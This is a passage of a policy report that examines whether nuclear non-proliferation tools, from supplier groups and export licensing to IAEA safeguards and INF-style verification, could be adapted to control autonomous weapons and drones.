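| Expert group, September 2026 | Debatable | Yes, unless the crew chose the specific tank | Yes, unless the crew chose the specific missile |

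A customs officer could apply the technology test, but it does not distinguish between the two versions of the munition, because the update changed nothing on the test's list. The tests of human role and function do separate the version that needs human permission from the one that doesn't. However, the two munitions look identical, and a country could import the first and turn it into the second overnight.

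The scope of the September text depends largely on what "capable" means. If the operator can turn off the confirmation step in the settings, the munition is already capable of attacking without it, and would count even if the army never changed the setting. If removing the step takes new code from the manufacturer, a government can argue that the munitions in its depot lack the capability. Its critics would reply that finding and recognising a tank is the hard part, and that a programmer might remove the confirmation step in an afternoon. In den Bosch's statement does not settle this. A strict reading could cover a large share of modern guided weapons, while a lenient one would let countries stockpile munitions that a software update could make autonomous.

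The ship's gun creates the opposite problem, because the September text covers it although hardly anyone campaigns against it. A gun such as the American Phalanx detects an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and fires, because a crew with only seconds to react may be too slow. The text does not exempt a weapon for being defensive or for shooting at objects. More than twenty countries have the Phalanx, so a non-proliferation treaty with this definition would have to recognise them all as holders or require some of them to give up their missile defences. States could exclude such guns by name. A general exemption for "defensive" weapons would be riskier, as it would bring back the test of purpose that the expert group rejected.

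Paragraph 25 has a deeper mismatch with a non-proliferation treaty because its exclusion depends on how a weapon is used. Under the exclusion, the updated munition is an autonomous weapon when it searches a valley for tanks, but not when its crew sends it after one particular tank. This makes sense for rules on use, since the law of armed conflict applies to each attack. An export official, however, has to classify the munition before anyone has planned an attack. A non-proliferation treaty would probably have to drop the exclusion and control everything with the capability, including missiles that have a search mode their owners rarely use.

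The expert group was not trying to solve this problem. On 3 September its chair deleted a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, according to that day's transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

### Weapons that target people, and very small weapons

Douglas doubts that a treaty on autonomous weapons will come soon, but expects that one would most likely follow the path of nuclear weapons and start with non-proliferation. Such a treaty would need to control an item that officials can recognise, and a narrower definition might identify one.

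The most popular candidate is autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC already wants to ban. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) described these as weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a similar prohibition covering weapons that target people by design or in practice. The expert group's text contains no such rule. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British campaign group Article 36 calls the prohibition critical for protecting civilians but thinks states are unlikely to fill the gap soon.

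This definition would exclude the ship's gun and the Harpy, which should make it easier for navies and air forces to accept. Whether a weapon meets it is also partly observable. A seeker that detects only radar emissions cannot hunt a person, whereas a small drone with a thermal camera and a fragmentation charge is plainly suited to it. The tank-hunting munition falls in between, because its camera can detect people as well as tanks and another update could add them to its list of targets. The ICRC's word "designed" also depends on purpose, and nobody can establish how a weapon is "used" until someone has used it. That is good enough for rules on conduct, but officials enforcing export controls would have to judge by the sensor and the warhead, and they would sometimes be wrong.

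The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues have suggested another approach, setting a minimum weight and explosive payload to rule out very small autonomous weapons. Their main worry is that one person might release thousands of them at once. A few grams of explosive can kill a person at close range, so a drone built to carry only that much could be tiny and cheap. Larger weapons would cost more, and a mass attack with them would be harder to hide.

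An old precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which European powers renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They reasoned that a projectile this small would hit only one soldier, whom an ordinary bullet would already put out of action, so the explosion merely added to the suffering. Anyone could check whether the rule covered an explosive projectile by weighing it. The rule did not hold completely, because once aircraft appeared, armies wanted small explosive rounds to shoot at them, and states came to tolerate that use.

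The great advantage of a weight limit is that a software update cannot change a drone's weight. But the limit would leave out heavier weapons, probably including the tank-hunting munition, which would then be legal both before and after its update. Officials also could not tell from a drone's weight whether it is autonomous. Ukraine and Russia use huge numbers of small explosive drones that a pilot steers by video, and an autonomous drone could weigh the same. Negotiators could prohibit all small armed drones, which neither country would accept in the middle of a war, or only the autonomous ones, which would again require officials to examine software. Commercial drones complicate a limit further because a soldier can replace a camera with a grenade in minutes.

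Limits on size and on anti-personnel use would work better together. A treaty could control small drones that combine an explosive charge, a camera and software for recognising people. This category includes the weapons that people most fear in the hands of armed groups, and officials could check for the charge and the camera, though not the software, by looking at the drone. But the treaty would not cover most of the autonomous weapons that armies want.

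### Starting talks without a definition

Some governments treat an agreed definition as a condition for negotiating. The Future of Life Institute calls this condition a "red herring" for states that do not want a treaty. It points out that negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions left the definition until the end, and that states signed the Biological Weapons Convention while still disagreeing about which agents and toxins counted as weapons-grade. Ireland told the expert group on 31 August that trying to agree on a watertight characterisation before negotiations was "futile".

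The events of autumn 2026 support this view. In September the states had a characterisation they could all accept. In November Russia still blocked the opening of formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the definition had been the main obstacle, agreement on paragraph 25 should have made more difference. A defender of the cautious states could answer that they had accepted only a working text, which left everyone free to reopen the question.

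Negotiators can settle a definition late in the talks but not after them, and the definition matters more for some treaties than for others. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. This is a test of purpose, and the convention has no inspectors to apply it. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then ran a very large secret weapons programme in breach of it. The loose definition was only one reason it could do so, but even if there had been inspectors, they would have had no agreed quantities to check against. A non-proliferation treaty depends on inspectors and exporters, so its definition must be much more precise.

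The cluster munitions talks are a more encouraging example. The negotiators exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic features to destroy or deactivate itself. They settled on these criteria during the talks, and officials can check most of them by examining the weapon. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could also begin with a rough text and refine it, but they would have fewer physical features on which to base a definition.

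## Controlling supply: materials, components and buyers

Article III of the 1968 NPT restricts sales of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using nuclear material but does not list that equipment, so exporters had no agreed definition. In 1971, fifteen governments began meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to work out what the phrase covered. By 1974 the group, known as the Zangger Committee, had a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for international inspection. The committee's working paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes how members kept adding to the list as enrichment technology changed. They last amended the list in November 2025.

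Suppliers of autonomous weapons could also start with a rough description of the items to be controlled and refine it over the years. Their control list would achieve little, though, unless it included something that buyers need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

### Why nuclear suppliers have leverage

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90% uranium-235, which takes a plant with a great many centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature but forms inside reactors, and a state then has to separate it from intensely radioactive used fuel in a reprocessing plant. A government that wants a bomb therefore needs at least one of these large industrial plants, and only a few companies make the specialised parts.

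India showed in 1974 that a buyer could misuse such plants when it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Some early participants, such as France, did not belong to the NPT, so the group could bind sellers that the treaty did not. It now has 48 participating governments, according to its presentation at the NPT review conference in May (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

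The group keeps two lists. Its own trigger list covers nuclear material, reactors, and plants and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Since 1992, members have generally exported these items to a non-nuclear state only if it accepts inspection of all its nuclear activities, not just the imported item. The second list covers dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. Members added it after learning that Iraq, an NPT member, had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. The group tries to keep this list short, and words each entry to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

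### From application to licence

Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group approves or refuses exports under its own law, and the group does not make these decisions. The UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* explains how this works in Britain.

A company applying for a licence describes the item, the buyer and the intended use, and gives the weight of each isotope if the shipment contains uranium or plutonium. Officials check whether the item is on the trigger list, and a specialist unit checks the sale against the group's guidelines. The unit then asks the buyer's government for four assurances: that nobody will use the item in a nuclear weapon, that nuclear material in the country has proper physical protection, that this material is under international inspection, and that the item will not go to another country without British consent. If the goods originally came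 from a third country, Britain needs that country's consent too. Exporters should allow about four months for the assurances, though a few take more than a year.

The rules are stricter for the most sensitive plants. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a country buying enrichment technology must be an NPT member in full compliance. The supplier should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%, and should try to deliver the equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy.

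For dual-use goods, officials must judge the buyer. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) tell them to consider whether the item suits its stated purpose, whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement and whether the buyer's country controls its own exports. A "catch-all" rule, added in 2004, requires a licence even for unlisted goods if they may be intended for a nuclear weapon.

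When one government refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, who are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a buyer could try the next supplier, and the first government would lose the business without keeping the goods from the buyer.

The group reports, in an account that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, that members have refused exports to few NPT parties and that nearly all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. This helps explain why importing countries tolerate the system. Most can buy what they need for a power station, and the suppliers can say they are enforcing a treaty that the buyers have signed.

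But the guidelines are not legally binding, and the members can make exceptions. In 2008 they agreed to allow exports to India's inspected civilian facilities, though India has nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT. India had promised, among other things, to separate its civilian and military facilities and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters saw the exception as a way to bring a major nuclear country closer to the rules, while critics objected that India had received the treaty's main reward without giving up its nuclear weapons.

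### Chips

An autonomous drone needs a computer, a sensor, motors, an airframe and software. The computer seems the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because chips are hard to make and their production is highly concentrated. The war in Ukraine has tested whether governments can keep ordinary chips away from a determined military.

Since Russia's 2022 invasion, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, have documented more than 12,000 components in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons recovered in Ukraine. They photograph the wreckage, record the markings on each part and ask the manufacturer where it went. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with the organisation, uses the results to assess export controls. Most of these weapons are not autonomous. The Shahed 136, an Iranian long-range attack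 drone that Russia now makes itself, normally flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. But autonomous drones depend on many of the same kinds of electronics.

The controls did not keep foreign parts out of these weapons. The investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components in 20 Shahed-type drones, and all but 15 came from companies based outside Russia and Iran. A third of the components in Russian missiles and drones carried the marks of companies based in the United States, as did 48% of those in Iranian drones and North Korean missiles. Supply could also be fast. One Shahed that came down in April 2023 contained a part that a Chinese company had made that January.

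Hayes found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold directly to the sanctioned weapons programmes. The parts were usually diverted further down the supply chain, through distributors and small trading companies, and many were not under export control when the manufacturer sold them. A nuclear exporter selling a reactor vessel does not face the problems that one European company described after its relay turned up in a North Korean missile. The company explained that the relay has many civilian uses, that the factory mass-produces it without serial numbers, and that the company cannot track it once a distributor resells it.

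The allies then wrote a better list, the Common High Priority List. By February 2024 it covered 50 customs categories, which included more than 90% of the components in the investigators' sample. Identifying the important parts was therefore feasible, but enforcing the list was harder. China and many other trading countries had not joined the 39 governments that restrict sales to Russia, and the two groups had not agreed to a "no undercut" rule. KB Navis, a Russian maker of satellite-navigation units for missiles, stopped importing from its European supplier immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China.

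The sanctions had some effect. In one Kh-69 cruise missile, 29% of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. Russia seems to have replaced foreign parts at some cost, at least for an expensive missile that it builds in small numbers. It has not done so for its cheap drones. Only about 7% of the components in the Russian drones that the investigators sampled were identifiably Russian, compared with about 36% in the missiles.

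Foreign parts also appear in a drone with more autonomy. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published an inventory of the parts in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could use AI to search for and select targets. The drone's computer combined a Chinese-made board with the American company Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module that robot makers use.

### Cameras, motors and airframes

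Most of the remaining hardware comes from China. By most estimates, the Chinese company DJI sells well over half of the world's commercial drones. Chinese factories also make many of the cameras, motors, batteries and flight controllers in drones assembled elsewhere. They produce about nine-tenths of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors use. China is therefore the country most likely to be able to restrict the supply of small drones on its own.

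China has started to use this power. From September 2023, it required export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and barred exports of civilian drones for military purposes. A year later, it revised the list of controlled parts. Russia and Ukraine still fight with large numbers of drones containing Chinese parts. In May 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, accused China of cutting off sales of DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while continuing to supply Russia. China denied the accusation.

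China has also used its control of supply for purposes unrelated to non-proliferation. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone. SIPRI describes some of China's recent export controls as retaliatory and coercive, and notes that China complains at the United Nations about other governments' "abuse" of such controls. Buyers are unlikely to accept a supplier as the enforcer of a treaty if they expect it to use the same controls in trade disputes.

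They can also look for other sources. In March 2025, the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 small attack drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. These drones may have cost more than ones with Chinese parts, but a country at war can accept that. Airframes are even harder to control, since small workshops can make them from materials with many other uses.

The volume of trade also makes drone parts hard to control. Ukraine's defence ministry reported buying more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024. Officials can spend four months on a licence for reactor equipment because there are few such sales and a mistake could be catastrophic. They could not review sales of motors and cameras for millions of drones as closely, and most buyers of those parts are hobbyists, farmers or film crews.

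### Software

Software would be the most logical thing to control, because it makes an otherwise ordinary drone autonomous, but it is also the easiest to copy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and notes that small models can run on consumer hardware. Civilian research also supplies much of what a weapons maker needs. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between civilian and military AI as unusually small. Its table of AI-enabled military systems, which range from targeting software to robot boats, includes developers in nine countries, including Estonia, Iran and India.

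Export law covers software, and nuclear suppliers have written rules for it. Their dual-use guidelines exempt programs that are in the public domain or on general sale. They also let a supplier send corrections for a product it has already exported legally, if the corrections do not improve what the product can do. Under a similar rule, the update that removes the confirmation step from a tank-hunting munition would need a new licence, because it adds a capability. This would address the problem of identical munitions only if the manufacturer applied for the licence. An army with capable programmers could also write the update itself, and object-recognition software that anyone can download would be exempt.

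Some software is scarcer. A military's recordings of enemy radar signals, or its labelled thermal images of enemy vehicles, take years to collect and have few civilian uses. Governments already keep much of this material secret, and a supplier group could agree not to transfer it. Such an agreement would make a buyer's weapons less reliable, though it probably wouldn't stop the buyer from having them.

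None of the five inputs is as good a bottleneck as enriched uranium. The finished weapon is easier to control than its inputs. Few companies could sell a munition like the Harpy, and Israel already licenses its export. A supplier group could restrict sales of complete autonomous munitions, along with their production lines and targeting data. These restrictions would mainly affect countries that want advanced weapons but cannot make them.

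### Private, digital and fast

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) identifies three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, had negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union, and Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist. They identified these differences even though they supported arms control and wanted the United States and China to begin talks on AI.

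AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. First, private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear technology. Second, AI is digital. It is developed in people's minds and in laboratories, and its deployment is hard to observe, whereas nuclear weapons took a vast infrastructure to produce and inspectors could count them. Third, nuclear arms control developed over decades, and Kissinger and Allison think AI is advancing and spreading too fast for lengthy negotiations.

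The second difference is weaker for autonomous weapons than for AI in general, because a drone is a physical object even though the software that makes it autonomous is not. The third is a serious problem for control lists, because the nuclear suppliers republish theirs through the IAEA every three years, and a drone maker may go through many designs in that time. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, accept all three differences and suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. They see more immediate use for confidence-building measures, in which rivals exchange information without agreeing to limits.

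Private leadership makes control harder, but companies can also refuse a sale or prohibit a use without waiting for a treaty. In April 2022, DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine to keep its drones out of the fighting, but both armies continued to get them through other sellers. Later that year, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model, though Unitree said it did not sell to the military. Both cases fit the investigators' finding in Ukraine that manufacturers lose control of a mass-market product once they have sold it.

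A company that provides software as a service keeps more control, because it can set conditions on use and cut off access. In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that existing models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. Defence officials thought that elected leaders and military commanders, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours of the breakdown, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said contained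 similar limits.

Anthropic could withhold its own product, but the department had other suppliers. Companies have no equivalent of the "no undercut" policy, and an agreement among competitors not to sell to a customer could break antitrust law. Governments usually use export controls to stop their companies from arming foreigners, whereas here a company tried to limit its own government, which could penalise it for doing so. Such restraint may delay a particular use or draw public attention to it, but it could limit who has autonomous weapons only if governments backed it with law.

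### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The closest existing model for controlling drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987. It now has 35 members, including Russia. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is an informal arrangement in which governments apply common guidelines through their own laws. It was originally meant to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but its guidelines also cover drones, whether or not they are armed.

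Category I contains the most sensitive items, including complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. A simple, early nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kg, and 300 km was roughly the depth of the smallest regions where a nuclear war seemed likely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that members should apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these systems and allow sales only on "rare occasions". Members may not export factories for making these systems at all.

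Category II includes drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload, and governments consider their export case by case. The MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that they are included because chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less than nuclear ones. It also tells officials to consider that an operator can trade payload for range, so the advertised figures are not enough to classify a drone.

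The table compares three drones, using approximate figures.

| Drone | Range | Payload | Treatment under the MTCR guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small battlefield attack drone | 10–20 km | A few kilograms | Not covered |
| Shahed 136 | Up to 2,000 km | About 50 kg | Category II, case by case |
| MQ-9 Reaper | More than 1,800 km | About 1,700 kg | Category I, strong presumption against export |

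Like a weight limit, the two thresholds are measurable but do not measure autonomy. A Reaper under constant human control faces the strictest rule, while a small drone that finds and attacks people on its own would face none. Thresholds low enough to cover the small drone would also cover many commercial aircraft.

The regime's record is hard to judge. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) counts three countries with cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 countries and one armed group in 2021. More might have acquired them without the regime, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many observers consider its standards effective. Iran's sale of Shahed drones to Russia shows one gap. Iran is not a member, so the guidelines did not stop the sale, and they do not forbid a member like Russia to import the drones or build its own.

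Until October 2023, a UN Security Council resolution supporting the 2015 nuclear deal placed Iran under a separate, binding restriction that used the MTCR's list. The Shahed's range put it well within that list, as Hayes points out, but Iran still sent Shaheds to Russia in 2022. Iran denied breaking the resolution, and Russia could veto any response by the Council.

### Two American reinterpretations

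American drone makers complained that the rules cost them sales without keeping large drones off the market. China, which has promised to follow the guidelines but is not a member, was selling armed drones to countries the United States had turned down. From 2017 the United States proposed relaxing the rules, but the members did not reach the consensus needed to change them.

In July 2020 the Trump administration unilaterally announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they flew no faster than 800 km an hour, a limit that still excluded most cruise missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, the Reaper and the large Global Hawk surveillance drone among the aircraft affected. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a New Paradigms Forum paper by an American official, defended the change by arguing that many modern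 drones fit the technical definition but pose no real threat of nuclear delivery. It calls the regime "gravely out of date" for such drones. The Biden administration kept the policy.

The second reinterpretation, in September 2025, went further. The State Department announced it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. According to Reuters (2025), this cleared the way for selling more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an official who told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The department said the MTCR remained important to national security.

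Supporters of relaxing the rules for drones have a reasonable case. A Reaper resembles a slow aircraft more than a missile, and a buyer refused by Washington may get a Chinese drone with fewer conditions. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that supplying allies with more capable American missiles and drones is "part of the solution" and that more radical reform is needed. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for missiles with conventional warheads.

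Both changes show how much a supplier group depends on its leading exporter. The United States helped create the MTCR, yet it could change its own policy without leaving the group or persuading the other 34 members. A supplier group for autonomous weapons would face stronger commercial pressure from the start, because its members would be restricting sales of the weapon itself.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members agree on control lists that include military drones and some civilian ones, depending partly on how long they can stay in the air. The lists cover drones well below the MTCR's thresholds. But members decide for themselves what to export. Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists, while China, Iran and Israel do not belong. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter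 of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, concludes that the MTCR and Wassenaar cover only parts of the threat and that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

### Keeping the weapons from armed groups

Almost no government wants militias or terrorist groups it opposes to get autonomous weapons. In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider the risk of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups, but the principle does not specify what they should do about either risk.

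A stronger precedent is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004. Shortly before, investigators had exposed a network led by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. The NPT binds governments and contained little about private traders. The Council therefore required every state to adopt laws barring non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports, transport and financing. The Council acted under its power to deal with threats to peace, so these duties apply even to countries that never signed the NPT.

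Resolution 1540 covers unmanned systems, including drones, but only those specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An autonomous drone with an ordinary explosive charge falls outside it. In 2017 the Security Council addressed such drones more directly in Resolution 2370, which urges states to stop the flow of weapons, including drones and their components, to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. A new resolution could apply the model of 1540 to autonomous weapons generally.

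Armed groups have already attacked people with simpler drones. In October 2016, a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and during the battle for Mosul the group dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters. Criminal gangs in Mexico have also dropped explosives from drones. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan.

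The Houthis in Yemen have larger weapons, and evidence from components links them to Iran's supply network. In 2023, investigators in Ukraine found a Japanese-made part in a Shahed drone. UN experts had seen the same model of part in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Hayes reports that the investigators, with the manufacturer's help, traced the components to a single production batch that had gone to a Hong Kong company in 2017.

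In *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), the roboticist Ronald Arkin and six colleagues, who disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons, proposed two steps against illicit use. The first was to adopt targeted multilateral controls to prevent large-scale sales of military-specific components and of robots that buyers could turn into weapons. The second was to build safeguards into the robots, such as geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of certain areas), a hard-wired kill switch, or control systems on chips that nobody can reprogram.

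Geofencing was tried in 2017, when DJI's software began blocking flights over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using DJI drones. Users could get around such limits with modified software or drones from other makers, so Arkin and colleagues also suggested building the controls into hardware. Hardware controls would be harder to defeat, but manufacturers would face higher costs and lose some ability to fix faults after a sale. A group that builds its own drones from separate parts would avoid the safeguards altogether.

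Denying supplies to armed groups still looks like the part of supply control that would transfer best. It avoids the dispute over recognised holders and can work with a broader definition. If a rule bans sending any armed drone to a militia, an exporter does not have to establish whether the drone is autonomous. Hayes recommends stronger checks on end users and more responsibility for distributors, rather than ever longer lists of goods, and such checks would be useful here. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must already assess the risk that exported weapons will be diverted.

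The limits are considerable, though. Iran supplies the Houthis deliberately, and other governments arm militias they regard as legitimate allies, so agreeing on which groups to cover could be as hard as agreeing on which states may keep the weapons. Groups without a sponsor can buy commercial drones and, increasingly, download software that recognises people or vehicles. Export controls are unlikely to prevent a small attack with such equipment, but they have a better chance of keeping a group from obtaining hundreds of reliable, factory-made munitions at once. The emphasis on large-scale sales in Arkin and colleagues' proposal makes most sense for this purpose.

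## Verification: checking that states comply

Export controls don't cover what a country makes at home or does with its purchases. Article III of the NPT therefore requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all its peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each lets the agency choose what to inspect from a list of eligible facilities.

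The IAEA's glossary describes safeguards as providing "credible" rather than absolute assurance. Inspectors do not have to detect every gram of diverted nuclear material, but a government considering a bomb should expect them to notice early enough for others to react, and so decide that the attempt isn't worth it.

### How the IAEA checks a nuclear plant

Verification starts before any nuclear material enters a new plant, when the government declares the plant's design to the IAEA, including its layout, the form and quantity of the material, and the material's route through the building. Inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches the declared design. They then divide it into accounting areas and choose the points where the operator must measure the material passing through. The operator keeps the accounting records, and the government reports the figures to the IAEA.

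Inspectors compare a state's records with its nuclear material. They can count and identify fuel assemblies, but they have to weigh and sample powders and liquids. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras watch storage areas, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again. They also make some visits at short notice and take environmental samples, which can pick up traces of undeclared work. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

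To plan this work, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material would matter. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match this conversion time.

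| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

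The one-month deadline for detecting diverted nuclear material is too long in the most important case. A state that already has plutonium metal and a finished bomb design could make the bomb's components in ten days.

### Balancing the books

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out whether any material is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

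Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 310 kg and measures 108.5 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 120 + 300 − 310 − 108.5 = 1.5 kg.

The 1.5 kg discrepancy could arise even if nobody has taken any plutonium, because every measurement has an error and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. If these errors together have a standard deviation of 1 kg, a plant that has lost no plutonium will show a discrepancy of less than 2 kg in about 95% of years. A result of 1.5 kg is therefore unremarkable, but a loss of 8 kg would be obvious.

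At a plant that handles twenty times as much plutonium with the same relative precision, the annual balance has a standard deviation of 20 kg. To keep false alarms down to one year in twenty, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 33 kg. They would then have only about an 11% chance of detecting a real loss of 8 kg. For a 95% chance, the standard deviation would have to be no more than about 2.4 kg. At large plants the IAEA therefore needs seals, cameras and frequent inspections in addition to the annual balance.

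### Undeclared sites and lost access

Careful accounting at declared plants does little to reveal a plant built in secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a weapons programme at undeclared sites while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. The agency began to strengthen its methods in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol. A government that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of certain equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places.

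The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA reported that by June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had the protocol. In a statement on the 2025 results, the EU said the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63.

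Inspectors also need governments to give them access. In June 2026 the director general of the IAEA (2026) told its board that for almost a year the agency had been shut out of the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025. It had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where nuclear material was. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the agency could not draw any conclusion about Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Verification failed once inspectors lost access, even though uranium is about as easy to verify as any controlled item will ever be.

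### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

Inspectors have sometimes had to tell apart weapons that looked the same. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as externally identical. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, so inspectors could measure the neutrons outside the missile and check whether the pattern fitted one warhead or three, without opening the missile or learning how the warhead worked.

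The negotiators had taken years to agree on such modest inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and sensitive production lines. The final treaty limited where inspectors could go. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones. American officials knew that some violations might go undetected and accepted that risk.

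These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

### Why the same methods fail for autonomous weapons

The neutron test worked because the banned missile differed physically from the permitted one. A tank-hunting munition that waits for an operator's approval before attacking has the same weight, camera and warhead as one that attacks without it, so no external instrument can distinguish them.

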